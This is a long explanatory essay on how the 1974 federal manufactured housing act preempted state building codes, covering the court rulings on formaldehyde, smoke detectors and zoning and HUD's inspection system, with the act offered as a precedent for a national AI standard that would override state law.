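# The 1974 manufactured housing act as a precedent for a national AI standard that overrides state law

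## What is federal preemption, and why did Congress want one code for mobile homes?

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. In 1974 the US Congress applied it to building codes, which had historically been the responsibility of states and cities. Congress directed the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to write one national construction code for mobile homes, the factory-built dwellings that federal law has called "manufactured homes" since 1980. It also barred states and cities from enforcing construction rules that differed from the federal ones. The code took effect in June 1976 and is the only national building code in the United States, according to HUD's *Manufactured Housing* (2016), an anniversary history of the program.

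Some in Washington now want one national rulebook for artificial intelligence (AI) that would override state AI laws. Supporters say companies cannot sensibly follow a patchwork of state rules. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an opponent, argued that a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would leave residents defenseless against, for example, a tenant-screening system that turns away families with children. An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data. Its developer is the company that trains it, and its deployer is whoever uses it in a product or a decision, such as the tenant-screening firm. A mobile home leaves the factory with walls, pipes and wiring that an inspector can measure against a code, but an AI model has no fixed physical specification. The value of the 1974 law as a precedent depends largely on how much that difference matters. Writers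 rarely make the comparison in print. The exceptions are minor trade commentary, such as MHProNews (2026), a manufactured-housing site that looks for lessons about housing in the campaign for AI preemption.

### How federal law overrides state law

Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when a state's laws conflict with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two main forms. In express preemption, the federal statute contains language overriding state law. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for instance, forbids states to impose slaughterhouse requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In implied preemption, courts infer the override from the structure and purpose of a federal law. Courts have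 found implied preemption where nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, where a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, and where federal regulation occupies a whole field, such as nuclear safety.

Federal rules also differ in whether they set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor because it leaves in place any state law that gives consumers more protection. The meat inspection act sets a ceiling, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that it displaced California slaughterhouse rules even if a slaughterhouse could have complied with both the state and federal rules. The 1974 housing act also set a ceiling, since a state could keep a rule on a feature the federal code covered only if that rule was identical to the federal one.

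A federal ceiling displaces state law only on the subject it covers, and courts can draw fine distinctions about what that subject includes. In a 1993 railroad case, *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood*, the Supreme Court held that federal speed limits displaced a claim that a train had been going too fast. The plaintiff could still argue that the crossing lacked adequate warning devices, because the federal rules on crossings did not cover that subject fully enough to displace state law.

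Many statutes also have a savings clause, which lists the state powers or lawsuits the statute leaves alone. The housing act's clause says that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", the judge-made law under which an injured buyer can sue a manufacturer. Such clauses protect less than they seem to. The federal car-safety law has a very similar one, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court relied on it in part when it ruled that the law did not expressly bar a suit against Honda. But the Court still rejected the suit because it conflicted with federal regulation. Since 2016, the Court has also refused to apply its old presumption against preemption to express preemption clauses, so the exact words Congress picks now matter a good deal.

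The arguments over preemption differ little between industries. Supporters of broad preemption cite the savings from uniform rules in a national market and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents, the Congressional Research Service notes, value policy experiments in the states, government closer to the voter, and state courts that can compensate people for harms regulators failed to foresee.

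### A national product under state codes

American factories produced about 100,000 mobile homes in 1960 and around 600,000 in 1973. By then mobile homes made up roughly a fifth of housing starts and 96 percent of new houses under $20,000, according to *Performance of Mobile Homes* (Pielert, Greene and colleagues, 1975), a study from the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. The buyers were mostly young families and retired people with modest incomes. The homes could be up to 70 feet long and had to reach their sites by road, so highway limits on width did much to determine their shape. Factories regularly sold across state lines. When Hurricane Agnes flooded Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, in 1972, some of the emergency homes came from as far away as Florida and Texas.

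Conventional builders worked under many different codes, but the mobile-home industry had a single technical standard, A119.1, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) published. It covered the body and frame, plumbing, heating and electrical systems. Three industry associations and the National Fire Protection Association sponsored the committee that wrote it, and the members included government officials, insurers and consumer groups. The standard was voluntary unless a state wrote it into law.

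States began writing and enforcing codes for mobile homes in the 1950s. Cooke, Zelenka and Tejuja found in *Mobile Home Construction Standards Adopted by State Regulatory Programs* (1975) that by July 1974 forty-five states had laws requiring regulation, almost all based on the ANSI standard. Hawaii, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wyoming had no program. ANSI revised the standard almost every year, and most states did not accept new editions automatically, so five editions were in force at once. Twenty-one states had also altered the text, in about 109 places.

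| Standard in force | States using it unamended | States using it with amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 edition | 3 | 0 |
| 1974 edition | 9 | 16 |
| 1973 edition | 6 | 2 |
| 1972 edition | 5 | 1 |
| 1969 edition | 1 | 0 |
| State's own code (California, Washington) | 0 | 2 |

Some of the changes affected how manufacturers built the homes. Arizona required ground-fault interrupters, which prevent shocks by cutting the current when it leaks. Florida required 100-amp electrical service, North Carolina restricted plastic water pipe, and Nevada restricted aluminum wire. A manufacturer shipping to all four states had to vary its wiring and plumbing by destination. State agencies could usually make such changes after a public hearing, without going back to the legislature.

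In *How housing regulation holds back innovation*, Kimberly Burnett (2026) writes that manufacturers faced thousands of state and local codes they could not practically follow. The count by Cooke and colleagues, which covered only state rules, suggests the problem was milder at the state level. Twenty-four of the forty-five states had adopted a national text without amending it, and many of the amendments elsewhere were probably clarifications. New editions of the national standard later included some of the states' changes, so the variation was of some use to the people who wrote the standard.

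These codes contained more than one type of rule. A design standard specifies what a product must be made of or how the maker must build it. Wisconsin's ban on black steel pipe in drains was a design standard. A performance standard sets a result that the product must achieve under a stated test. For example, the national fire association's version of A119.1 limited wall and ceiling finishes to a flame-spread score of 200 in a laboratory tunnel test. A process standard prescribes steps for the maker, such as testing, documenting and reporting. Burnett describes a related idea in housing, under which regulators would certify a factory's whole production system and then streamline approval of the homes it makes. Burnett complains that design standards discourage new materials, because a builder who wants to use one has to spend time and money on a waiver.

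The state where a factory stood did most of the enforcement. Some states used their own inspectors, and others hired independent firms. States that combined the two typically had officials approve the plans and a contractor inspect the plant. According to Cherokee County, North Carolina, the state required every home built for sale there from September 1971 to carry a label of compliance with A119.1, issued by an approved independent organization. States typically allowed in homes from other states with equivalent codes and enforcement, but equivalence was harder to find because states used different editions and amendments of the standard.

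### Fires, wind and bad workmanship

Mobile homes caught fire about as often as other houses. But statistics collected at the National Bureau of Standards by Budnick and Klein (1979), in *Mobile Home Fire Studies*, show that the injuries, danger to life and damage per fire were three to five times as great. The design was probably the reason. Combustible wall and ceiling panels, the shape of the rooms and the amount of burnable material in them could quickly turn a small fire into a large one. Congress knew of the problem before it legislated. In the 92nd U.S. Congress (1971–72), the opening statement at a House hearing on fire named skyscrapers and mobile homes as two kinds of building with unsolved fire problems.

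Nobody had tested the suspicion about wall panels either. The Bureau started its fire project in 1974, and HUD had it expanded in 1975. The engineers eventually set ninety full-scale fires in typical single-wide homes.

There is less evidence on wind. The Nebraska Legislature debated a bill that would have required manufacturers to build in tie-downs, which anchor a home in a storm, and required the wiring and the whole structure to pass a state inspection. Pielert and colleagues observed that fire and wind got most of the publicity, while owners seemed more widely concerned with how their homes worked from day to day. The researchers also complained that organized documentation of any of these problems was scarce.

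Some evidence came from the roughly 18,000 mobile homes that HUD bought for victims of Hurricane Agnes. HUD bought them so hurriedly that it often could not specify compliance with A119.1 or any state's code. The Bureau's engineers later coded the repair orders for 2,881 of these homes and inspected 257 homes in the field. Because homes bought in a rush are a poor sample of the national stock, the engineers also gathered complaints about more than 967 privately owned homes. Their first report, on methods, appeared in February 1975, six months after the act became law. When it passed the act, Congress had good evidence that fires in mobile homes did unusual harm, but much less evidence about which construction rules would reduce it.

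### Who asked for a federal law

The loudest demand on record came from consumers. Ralph Nader's newspaper column *Mobile Chickens Coming Home to Roost*, from about 1972, described two years of angry letters to Washington about walls that were not anchored to the floor, cracked floors and worthless warranties. Many of the homes came from leading members of the manufacturers' association. Nader called the industry's code weak and rarely enforced, and considered the association's talk of compliance a way to "stave off federal standards." He thought neither motor vehicle law nor housing codes properly covered mobile homes. Senator Warren Magnuson had already warned the industry to reform itself. Senator Wendell Ford recalled at a later Senate hearing that the Federal Trade Commission had also spent three years investigating the whole industry before it began writing a rule on sales and service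 in 1975.

HUD's accounts, written decades afterward, give more weight to manufacturers' concerns. According to the HUD history, the cost of meeting several states' standards was straining an industry that depended on low prices. The history also cites the growing number of fire deaths and President Lyndon Johnson's attention to cities and housing after the riots of 1968. Congressional hearings in the 1960s and 1970s then led to the act. Hollar (2023), who works at HUD, likewise writes in *Regulatory Impact Analysis of Manufactured Home Construction and Safety Standards* that Congress wanted both to ease the burden on manufacturers and to protect consumers. Hollar adds that federal supervision relieved states that lacked the resources to enforce a code properly.

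In May 1973 the National Commission on Fire Prevention and Control (1973) sent the president a report on fire losses across the country. The commission concluded that fire prevention, including fire codes, should remain mainly a local responsibility because local governments understood local conditions better than a federal agency could. It wanted the federal government to fund research, collect data, help with training and regulate the flammability of materials, and it proposed a new fire administration inside HUD to coordinate this work. Fifteen months later Congress went much further for mobile homes, giving HUD the power to set a national code that overrode state standards.

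Congress put the mobile home provisions in Title VI of a much larger bill, the *Housing and Community Development Act of 1974*, whose first title dealt with community development. According to Congress.gov's page on the act, Senator John Sparkman of Alabama introduced it as S. 3066 on February 27, 1974. The banking committees of both chambers handled the bill, and it became Public Law 93-383 on August 22, 1974.

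The declared purposes of Title VI were to reduce "the number of personal injuries and deaths", insurance costs and property damage from mobile-home accidents, and to improve the homes' quality and durability. The original text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Findings and purposes*, does not mention lower prices, interstate trade or relief for manufacturers. Congress added affordability, uniform standards and innovation to the list only in 2000. Uniformity was already part of the design in 1974, since the law banned differing state rules, but Congress justified the law to the public as a safety measure.

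Title VI took effect 180 days after enactment, and HUD had one year from enactment to issue its first standards. The federal code came into force on June 15, 1976. HUD took many of its provisions, including the flame-spread limit of 200, from the standard that most states already used.

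## What did the 1974 act take away from states and cities, and what did it leave them?

The 1974 act bars differing state and local rules only for features of the home that a federal standard covers. States and cities kept their authority over features HUD has not addressed, foundations, and common-law suits by injured buyers. Most court decisions so far have also left them authority over zoning.

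The preemption clause is section 5403(d) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. In the Code's *Construction and safety standards* (1997), it is still a single sentence, unchanged since 1974 except for the newer name for the homes. *Choate v. Champion Home Builders Company* (2000), a Tenth Circuit decision about smoke detectors, compares it with the clause in the 1966 car-safety act, and the two match almost word for word. The car law displaces a state "safety standard" that differs from the federal one, while the housing law displaces any differing standard "regarding the construction or safety" of a home, so on its face it also covers rules about workmanship.

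### When a state rule falls

A state or local rule falls under the clause only if a federal standard is in effect and the rule concerns the construction or safety of a home that the act covers, applies to the "same aspect of performance" as the federal standard, and is not identical to that standard.

Most of these conditions came up in a Wisconsin dispute over formaldehyde, an irritant gas that plywood and particleboard give off. After consumers complained, the state's Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations (DILHR) limited formaldehyde in the indoor air of new mobile homes to 0.4 parts per million, starting in October 1981. Three manufacturers sued. While their appeal was pending, HUD issued a standard that took effect on February 11, 1985. It limited emissions from the materials, measured in a test chamber, to 0.2 parts per million for plywood and 0.3 for particleboard, but set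 no limit for the air in a finished home. In *Liberty Homes, Inc. v. DILHR* (1985), the Court of Appeals of Wisconsin upheld the state rule for homes designed and built before the federal standard took effect and struck it down for later ones. A petition for review by the state's supreme court was pending when the opinion went to press.

A state keeps its authority over a subject until a federal standard on it takes effect. The court held that Wisconsin could regulate in the meantime, even though its officials knew that HUD had started work on the subject in June 1979. HUD took more than five years to finish. The act therefore preempts state law one subject at a time, and how long states can keep regulating depends on how quickly HUD works. The delay was of limited benefit to Wisconsin's residents, however, because an injunction stopped the department from processing their complaints until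 the appeal was over.

In 1992 Congress used this feature of the act to enforce a deadline. It gave HUD a year to issue final rules on insulation and energy efficiency. If HUD missed the date, states could set their own rules, provided these were at least as strict as a particular draft standard for low-rise housing. Manufacturers would then have lost their federal protection from stricter state rules on that one subject.

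The act covers only some factory-built homes. The Fifth Circuit's *Texas Manufactured Housing Association, Inc. v. Nederland* (1996) quotes a Texas definition, which tracks the federal one, of a dwelling on a permanent chassis that can be transported in one or more sections. The dwelling must be at least eight feet wide or forty feet long on the road, or at least 320 square feet once installed. Modular homes are also factory-built, but they have no permanent chassis and go onto permanent foundations. The current U.S. Code's *Construction and safety standards* requires HUD to exclude a structure if the manufacturer certifies that it is meant only for a permanent foundation, that it is not meant to be moved afterward, and that it complies with a recognized model, state or local building code. Homes excluded this way remain under state and local rules.

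A manufacturer can therefore choose, to some extent, which standards its homes must meet. Champion Home Builders offered its Model 560 home in two versions, one built to HUD's standards and one to the Uniform Building Code, a model code for ordinary buildings. According to the Tenth Circuit, only the Uniform Building Code version had a smoke detector with a backup battery.

It is usually clear whether a rule concerns construction or safety, but the parties in Wisconsin disputed this for a limit on formaldehyde in indoor air. The manufacturers argued that the limit was not a "design and construction" rule, so state law gave the department no power to issue it. The Court of Appeals of Wisconsin disagreed because the limit in effect required manufacturers to use materials that emit little formaldehyde. The department therefore had authority under state law, but the limit was a construction standard,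 which the federal clause displaces. The department also tried to save the rule for homes resold within two years of manufacture. The court reasoned that a used home could pass only if the factory had built it to pass, so the rule would still have governed manufacturing.

The hardest question was whether the state rule and HUD's standard covered the "same aspect of performance." The department argued for a narrow reading. Its rule covered the air in a finished home under ordinary ventilation, whereas HUD tested particleboard and paneling separately before installation. HUD had no limit for carpets, drapes or fiberboard, which also emit formaldehyde. But by the department's own estimate, particleboard accounted for 44 percent of the formaldehyde in a mobile home and paneling for another 20 percent. The manufacturers argued that because HUD regulated the sources of roughly two-thirds of the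 formaldehyde, its standard displaced a state rule on the total.

The court agreed with the manufacturers for two reasons. The 1974 act told HUD to meet "the highest standards of protection", and the judges thought that if HUD did so, no room remained for a state rule on the same problem. HUD was also aiming at the same result as Wisconsin. Its target was 0.4 parts per million indoors, and it had chosen to test materials because the tests were reliable and could catch a violation before a home was sold. The judges had little precedent beyond two 1969 cases on the identical phrase in the car-safety act. Both involved Chrysler, and in one the panel had split over whether to read the phrase narrowly or broadly.

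The act overrode Wisconsin's air quality standard for manufactured homes because it measured something different from HUD's standard, even though both had the same target. It also overrode the state's warning label, because HUD's standard included a notice with different wording. A state that wants to keep a rule on a subject HUD covers has to copy the federal text, so it can enforce the rule but not improve it.

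### Gaps, foundations and the 2000 amendment

Section 5422(a) of the act preserves state authority over any construction or safety issue on which HUD has set no standard, and the Senate report on the 1974 bill described the arrangement in similar terms. The Tenth Circuit noted that the car-safety act at issue in *Geier*, the Honda case, had no such provision. How much authority states keep depends on how a court defines an "issue". If the issue in Wisconsin had been emissions from carpets, the state could have regulated them, since HUD had no standard for carpets. If the issue was formaldehyde in the home, HUD had already dealt with it. The Wisconsin decision points toward the broader definition, and on its reasoning even a rule confined to carpets might have been preempted.

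In December 2000 Congress rewrote much of section 5403. It kept the original sentence of the preemption clause and added two after it. It also changed what HUD had to do for the public in return for displacing state rules.

| Subject | Text before the amendment | Text since December 27, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| What federal standards must achieve | They must be reasonable and meet "the highest standards of protection", taking existing state and local laws into account | They must be "reasonable and practical", meet "high standards of protection" consistent with the act's purposes, and be performance-based unless that is clearly inappropriate |
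| How to read the preemption clause | No instruction | "Broadly and liberally", so that differing state or local requirements do not affect the uniformity of the standards or federal supervision of the industry |
| Foundations and supports | No mention in the clause | States may set and enforce standards, within limits |

As the first two rows show, Congress told courts to read preemption more broadly but asked for somewhat less protection from the federal standards that override state and local ones. The Wisconsin judges had justified their broad reading partly by the duty to meet the "highest" standards, a word Congress has since removed. After 2000 a court could reach the same result by citing the new instruction, but it could no longer say that Congress had promised residents the best available protection in exchange. The amendment also made a consensus committee of industry, consumer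 and public members responsible for drafting proposed standards.

Under the U.S. Code, a state may regulate the foundations of manufactured homes within its borders, along with their stabilizing and support systems, such as piers and anchors. Its rules must fit the purposes of the act and be "consistent with the design of the manufacturer", and they are subject to the act's separate section on installation. A state with soft soil or frequent storms can require stronger anchoring, but it cannot use an anchoring rule to force a redesign of the home.

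### Lawsuits by injured buyers

Courts have had to reconcile the act's savings clause, section 5409(c), with its preemption clause. Read alone, the preemption clause might cover lawsuits too, because a jury that finds a home defective is in a sense applying a standard that may differ from HUD's.

The problem reached the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears cases from Oklahoma, after a fatal fire. Duane Choate bought a home made by Champion in 1997, and about six weeks later it caught fire at night. Choate was hurt, and Clinton Madewell, who had gone in to rescue him, died of burns. The home had a smoke detector that ran on household current, as HUD's standard required. Choate said it never sounded because the fire had cut the power. He and Madewell's estate sued under Oklahoma product liability law. They argued that Champion should have added a backup battery, which would have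 cost about five dollars, or at least warned that the detector would fail in a power cut. The trial court held that federal law barred the claim.

The Tenth Circuit reversed. It accepted that a common-law duty could count as a state "standard" if the preemption clause stood alone. But the Supreme Court had just concluded in *Geier* that the car-safety act's preemption clause covered only statutes and regulations, because the act's savings clause implied that some lawsuits would survive. The Tenth Circuit read the housing act the same way.

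That ruled out express preemption, but Honda had still won because the suit conflicted with federal policy, and Champion made the same argument. The owner of a 1987 Accord had claimed that the car should have had an airbag. The federal standard deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint, because regulators wanted a mix of devices and a gradual introduction. A verdict that every car needed an airbag would have removed that choice. HUD's smoke-detector rule was different because it required "at least one" detector wired into the home's circuit. Champion conceded that nothing in HUD's rules stopped it from adding a battery, and a manufacturer could easily comply with both those rules and an Oklahoma jury's verdict.

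Champion objected that such suits would strip the act of its substance, and the objection has some force. If Oklahoma's legislature had required backup batteries, the preemption clause would probably have voided the law, because it would have covered the same aspect of performance as HUD's rule and differed from it. Yet an Oklahoma jury may hold Champion liable for leaving the battery out. The federal standard therefore limits what legislatures can require but is only a minimum for juries, even though the threat of large verdicts may lead a manufacturer to change its product just as a statute would. The court answered that the act's declared purposes did not include shielding manufacturers from stricter common-law duties, and it found the Senate report too vague to suggest otherwise.

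The distinction gives an agency some control over which lawsuits its standards block. A standard that sets only a minimum, like HUD's smoke-detector rule, does not block them. If the agency explains that it has deliberately kept several options open, as the Department of Transportation did with passive restraints, a suit that would close off one of those options is likely to fail.

The amendment came five months after the Tenth Circuit's July 2000 ruling. Its longer list of purposes weakened the court's argument, but Congress left the savings clause unchanged, and common-law claims have survived since. In *Harrison v. Skyline Corporation* (2009), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia quoted the amended text in full and still let a formaldehyde claim proceed. Ronald and Brenda Harrison had bought a Skyline home in 1995 and fell ill after six years in it. The floor decking apparently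 met HUD's emission limits. The Harrisons alleged that factory workers had swept sawdust and scraps of the decking into the heating ducts, where hot air drove formaldehyde into the rooms.

Skyline argued that the suit would obstruct federal policy. The court disagreed because HUD had no standard on factory waste in ducts and the Harrisons were not challenging the emission limits. It noted that courts in Louisiana, Ohio, Texas and Missouri had also found no express preemption of formaldehyde suits. It allowed the Harrisons to present tests of the air in their home, although HUD had rejected an air standard in favor of regulating materials. They could use the tests only to prove negligence, not to argue that HUD's limits were too lax.

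In the Wisconsin and West Virginia cases, the act restricted state regulators more than juries. Wisconsin's regulators could not set a limit for formaldehyde in indoor air once HUD had acted, but a West Virginia jury could hear measurements of the same gas in the same kind of home and award damages. A suit that attacks the federal limit itself, for example by claiming that boards emitting 0.3 parts per million are inherently dangerous, would be less likely to succeed, because the court in the West Virginia case confined its holding to claims that do not challenge HUD's limits.

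### Zoning

The act does not mention zoning, the local rules on what people may build and where. A city that cannot change the construction code may still be able to keep manufactured homes off a given street. Owners and manufacturers have argued in several cases that excluding the homes amounts to changing the code, and they have mostly lost.

In *Scurlock v. City of Lynn Haven* (1988), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that federal law displaced a Florida city's ordinance. *State and federal preemption in the mobile home arena* reports that the city barred homes from certain districts if they did not meet the Southern Standard Building Code and two electrical codes, or if they lacked a state agency's seal. It allowed other homes in special mobile-home districts or unzoned areas. The Scurlocks wanted to put their home on a lot in a restricted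 district, and the city's building inspector agreed that they would get a permit if it met the Southern code, so the safety code was the only obstacle. The Florida Attorney General later quoted the court's reason, that a city cannot pursue "land use and planning through the guise of a safety provision" that federal law preempts.

The case is a little less important than it looks, because the Scurlocks could have kept their home on the lot even without the federal act. The ordinance, as the city applied it to them, also conflicted with a Florida statute on how localities may treat such homes, according to excerpts from the opinion on the legal site Syfert.

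The Scurlock court also remarked that Lynn Haven could undoubtedly have excluded mobile homes from the district altogether. Oddly, then, a city breaks federal law if it admits only manufactured homes that meet a stricter safety code, but not if it admits none. The rule protects HUD's authority over the code but does little for a family that wants to live in the district.

The Fifth Circuit considered a broader exclusion in 1996. Since 1970 the city of Nederland, Texas, had allowed "trailer coaches" only in authorized trailer parks. In 1994 A.J. Waller, who had owned a lot there since 1959, applied to replace its dilapidated house with a new manufactured home on a permanent foundation. The city refused, and Waller and the state's manufactured housing association sued. They argued that the city was applying a hidden construction standard like the one in Lynn Haven, citing city officials' testimony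 that such a home would not satisfy the "local building code".

The Fifth Circuit ruled for the city. Nederland's ordinance was meant to protect property values and did not refer to any safety or construction standard. The plaintiffs had never identified which requirements of the local code a manufactured home would fail, and without that evidence the court would not treat the ordinance as a disguised safety rule. But Nederland did allow modular homes on private lots, and Texas law required those homes to meet local building codes. The city was in effect accepting factory-built homes that followed its own code and refusing those that followed HUD's. The plaintiffs emphasized this difference in their constitutional claims, which also failed, but it could equally have supported their argument that the city preferred one construction code to another.

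The same court soon extended the ruling to an ordinance in La Porte, Texas, that excluded manufactured housing by name from one class of residential district. The Fifth Circuit held that the Nederland decision "essentially forecloses" the association's challenge.

Spalding County, Georgia, went further in regulating the design of homes. In January 1994 it divided manufactured homes into classes and allowed one class in any residential district. To qualify for that class, a home had to be more than sixteen feet wide and have ordinary shingles and siding, a masonry wall around its base and a roof that rose at least four inches per horizontal foot. Other homes needed an exception to go in residential districts, and most ended up in planned communities. Manufacturers challenged the ordinance, and the trial court struck down the roof requirement. It awarded $28,580 in damages and more than $250,000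 in legal fees and expenses.

In *Georgia Manufactured Housing, Inc. v. Spalding County* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit reversed. It read *Scurlock* to mean that the act overrides standards that protect consumers from hazards. The county had adopted its roof rule because it did not want low-pitched roofs in its residential areas, not to protect consumers from hazards. The court called this a matter of "aesthetic compatibility" and left it to the county.

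The trial court had found that the rule forced manufacturers to build hinged roofs, which fold down for the road. Workers then had to install the ventilation and interior supports at the site, where the home needed a separate HUD inspection and approval. The rule had therefore changed how factories built homes, and it applied to a part of the house that HUD regulates. The appeals court replied that the homes still had to meet every HUD standard. It added that if no home could satisfy both HUD and the county, the county would merely have excluded all manufactured homes from its residential districts, which *Scurlock* allowed.

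The Georgia decision is hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin formaldehyde case. The Wisconsin court considered the rule's effect on the factory and reasoned that a limit on formaldehyde in the air was really a rule about materials. In Georgia, the effect on the factory made no difference because the county wanted nicer-looking neighborhoods. Together, the decisions make the purpose of a local rule more important than its effect on production. This test favors cities, because a good lawyer can describe many requirements as matters of appearance or property values.

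Manufacturers also challenged state and local rules under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits state burdens on interstate trade, but lost in Wisconsin, Nederland and Spalding County. The Spalding court accepted that the roof rule raised costs, but said that higher prices and inconvenience fell equally on manufacturers inside and outside Georgia. Unless a federal standard displaced a local rule, the expense of complying with different rules in different places was not enough to overturn it.

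### Does the 2000 amendment reach zoning?

All of those zoning decisions came before Congress told courts to read the preemption clause "broadly and liberally". That instruction is meant to keep "disparate State or local requirements or standards" from affecting the uniformity of HUD's standards or the "Federal superintendence of the manufactured housing industry".

The last phrase closely resembles a HUD regulation already in force, which forbids a state or locality to "take any action that stands as an obstacle" to the purposes of Congress. The test is whether a state could enforce its rule "without impairing the Federal superintendence of the manufactured home industry". The trial court in Georgia had relied heavily on this regulation. The Eleventh Circuit felt bound by its own precedent to accept it, but was "not entirely convinced" that it was valid, because it seemed to go further than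 the statute. Two years later Congress amended the statute to include much the same phrase, which gave HUD a better answer to that doubt.

The amendment can reasonably be read to cover some zoning. A zoning condition is a local "requirement" even if it is not a safety standard, and it can affect the industry. In 2000 Congress also added wider home ownership to the act's purposes, and exclusionary zoning works against that goal. The Spalding decision relied on the presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court has since dropped for clauses of this kind.

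The argument that the act does not preempt zoning relies on the same sentence. That sentence tells courts how to read preemption "under this subsection", and the subsection still concerns construction and safety standards on the same aspect of performance. Reading those words broadly does not obviously turn a decision about land into a decision about construction. Zoning is among the most familiar powers of local government, and by 2000 courts had refused several times to apply the act to it. If Congress had wanted to reverse those rulings, it could have mentioned zoning, as it mentioned foundations.

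In *King v. City of Bainbridge* (2003), the Supreme Court of Georgia held that a zoning ordinance could treat mobile homes differently without infringing federal safety standards (FindLaw). The city had sued Ethel King to enforce an ordinance that kept her from placing a mobile home in a residential district (Leagle), and she argued that federal law preempted it. The majority distinguished *Scurlock* because the ordinances in the two cases were so different, and it cited a South Carolina decision that had let a city exclude manufactured homes from a district while admitting modular ones. A dissent cited *Scurlock* and the preemption clause and called the ordinance an unconstitutional encroachment on federal law (Cetient).

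The amendment is probably stronger against some ordinances than others. A flat exclusion like Nederland's leaves HUD's standards uniform and only reduces the number of places where a manufacturer can sell. A minimum roof pitch makes the manufacturer build one home for Spalding County and another for the county next door, which is much closer to the disparity that Congress described. If a court revisited the earlier decisions, the Georgia roof rule would be easier to strike down than Nederland's exclusion, even though the exclusion does more harm to buyers.

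HUD has not always kept to its claims about what the act preempts. In 2017, a Texas official told the state's attorney general that HUD had asserted preemption in a dispute over certification labels on salvaged homes, then reversed its position. The attorney general had to consider the question because retailers could no longer tell whether Texas law still allowed them to remove the labels. The dispute did not involve zoning, but it suggests that a broadly worded clause can leave even the agency in charge unsure of the clause's limits.

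Some states have themselves limited their cities' power to exclude manufactured homes. The National Consumer Law Center's *Advocating at the local level* (2022) describes statutes that require localities to allow manufactured homes in at least some single-family districts. Other statutes require only that a locality allow them somewhere within its borders, which a city can satisfy with a mobile-home park. Many of these laws still let a city add its own requirements or treat a manufactured home as a "conditional use".

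## How is the national housing code written, checked and enforced?

HUD enforces the code mostly through state agencies and private firms that it has approved. Manufacturers pay these inspectors and usually choose them. States can take part, but they must enforce the federal text without changes. Some rules specify dimensions or parts, while others specify a result and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it.

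### From drawing to label

A manufacturer with a new model first sends its plans to a design agency, which HUD calls a design approval primary inspection agency. The rules are in *Subpart H—Primary Inspection Agencies* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The manufacturer must submit floor plans, drawings, calculations and test records for the home's structural, electrical and mechanical systems. The agency replies with a list of departures from the code. Once the manufacturer has dealt with them, the agency stamps each drawing and each sheet of test results. If drawings and calculations cannot show whether a design complies, the agency must require tests.

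The design agency also approves the factory's quality assurance manual. According to the eCFR's *Subpart A—General*, the manual describes the production line station by station, lists the required tests and inspections, and gives the job title of the person responsible for each inspection. This process standard applies alongside the construction rules. Every factory inspector in the country must accept a stamped design or manual, although HUD may review either at any time. A manufacturer that ships to several states therefore needs only one approval.

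A production agency inspects the factory. The design agency can also do this job if HUD has approved it for both roles. Before the production agency issues any certification labels, its staff follow at least one home through every stage of the production line. They check the home against the approved design, and against the code itself only where the design is not specific. If the home fails, they inspect more homes until they are satisfied with the factory.

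After that, the agency must visit often enough to see every home at some stage of production. On each visit the inspector examines every visible part of every home on the line. An inspector who arrives after workers have closed the walls cannot see the wiring behind them, so the system depends heavily on the factory's own checks. When an inspector finds a fault, the factory must correct it before the home leaves, and the agency must make sure that other homes in the plant do not share it. The inspector can also put a red tag on the home, and only the agency may remove the tag. If the same station keeps producing faults, the agency must visit more often. It can also withhold labels from a factory that ignores its manual, and retailers may not sell a new home without a label.

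The label is an aluminum plate, two inches by four, on the outside of each section of the home. Each label has its own number, and the agency must be able to account for every label it has obtained. The manufacturer, not the inspector, certifies on the label that "to the best of the manufacturer's knowledge and belief" the home conforms to the federal standards. A data plate inside records the wind and roof-load zones for which the manufacturer designed the home.

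### Who pays the inspectors

The manufacturer negotiates "reasonable fees" with both agencies and pays them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *DAPIA services* (2014). It chooses its design agency. It also chooses its production agency, except in states where the government has reserved factory inspection for itself and sets the fee.

A manufacturer can replace the private agency that inspects its homes, which gives the agency a reason to be lenient. HUD's rules address part of this risk. An agency may not share managers with a manufacturer whose homes it checks or profit from owning the manufacturer's stock. The agency's managers, engineers and inspectors may not own that stock either, and the manufacturer may not have any influence over their job security. An agency also may not approve a design that its own engineers helped to prepare. But the rules expressly allow the manufacturer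 to pay the agency for inspections, so they do not stop it from switching to a more lenient one.

HUD guards against lenient inspectors mainly by inspecting them too. Before HUD fully accepts a design agency, it or its contractor reviews at least one design and one manual, chosen at random from those the agency has approved. Monitoring continues afterward, partly through joint teams that can include state officials. HUD can disqualify an agency that performs badly, but when deciding whether to do so, it must consider the effect on manufacturers and try not to disrupt production unnecessarily. This may make HUD reluctant to remove an agency that serves many factories.

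Manufacturers also pay for much of this supervision. The U.S. Code's *Manufactured Home Construction and Safety Standards* (2011) lets HUD collect a fee from them to cover monitoring, the program's staff, grants to state agencies and the committee that drafts the standards. HUD can change the fee only if Congress authorizes it in an appropriations act. The same law requires HUD to use separate and independent contractors for monitoring and inspection.

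### What state agencies may do

A state can ask HUD to approve its plan for enforcing the code. The office that runs the plan, called a state administrative agency, may help monitor inspectors. The state may also become a design or production agency. HUD's stated policy is to involve the states as much as their abilities and the public interest allow.

A state that joins in enforcement cannot alter the code. The eCFR calls the federal arrangements "the exclusive system for enforcement" and forbids a state to run a parallel one, even to enforce standards identical to HUD's. A state may not reinspect a labeled home as a condition of sale, require its own label or order repairs that federal law does not require. It may keep consumer protections, such as warranty rules, that respond to individual complaints. The 1974 act thus displaced state inspection systems as well as state standards, but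 it allows states to enforce the federal code.

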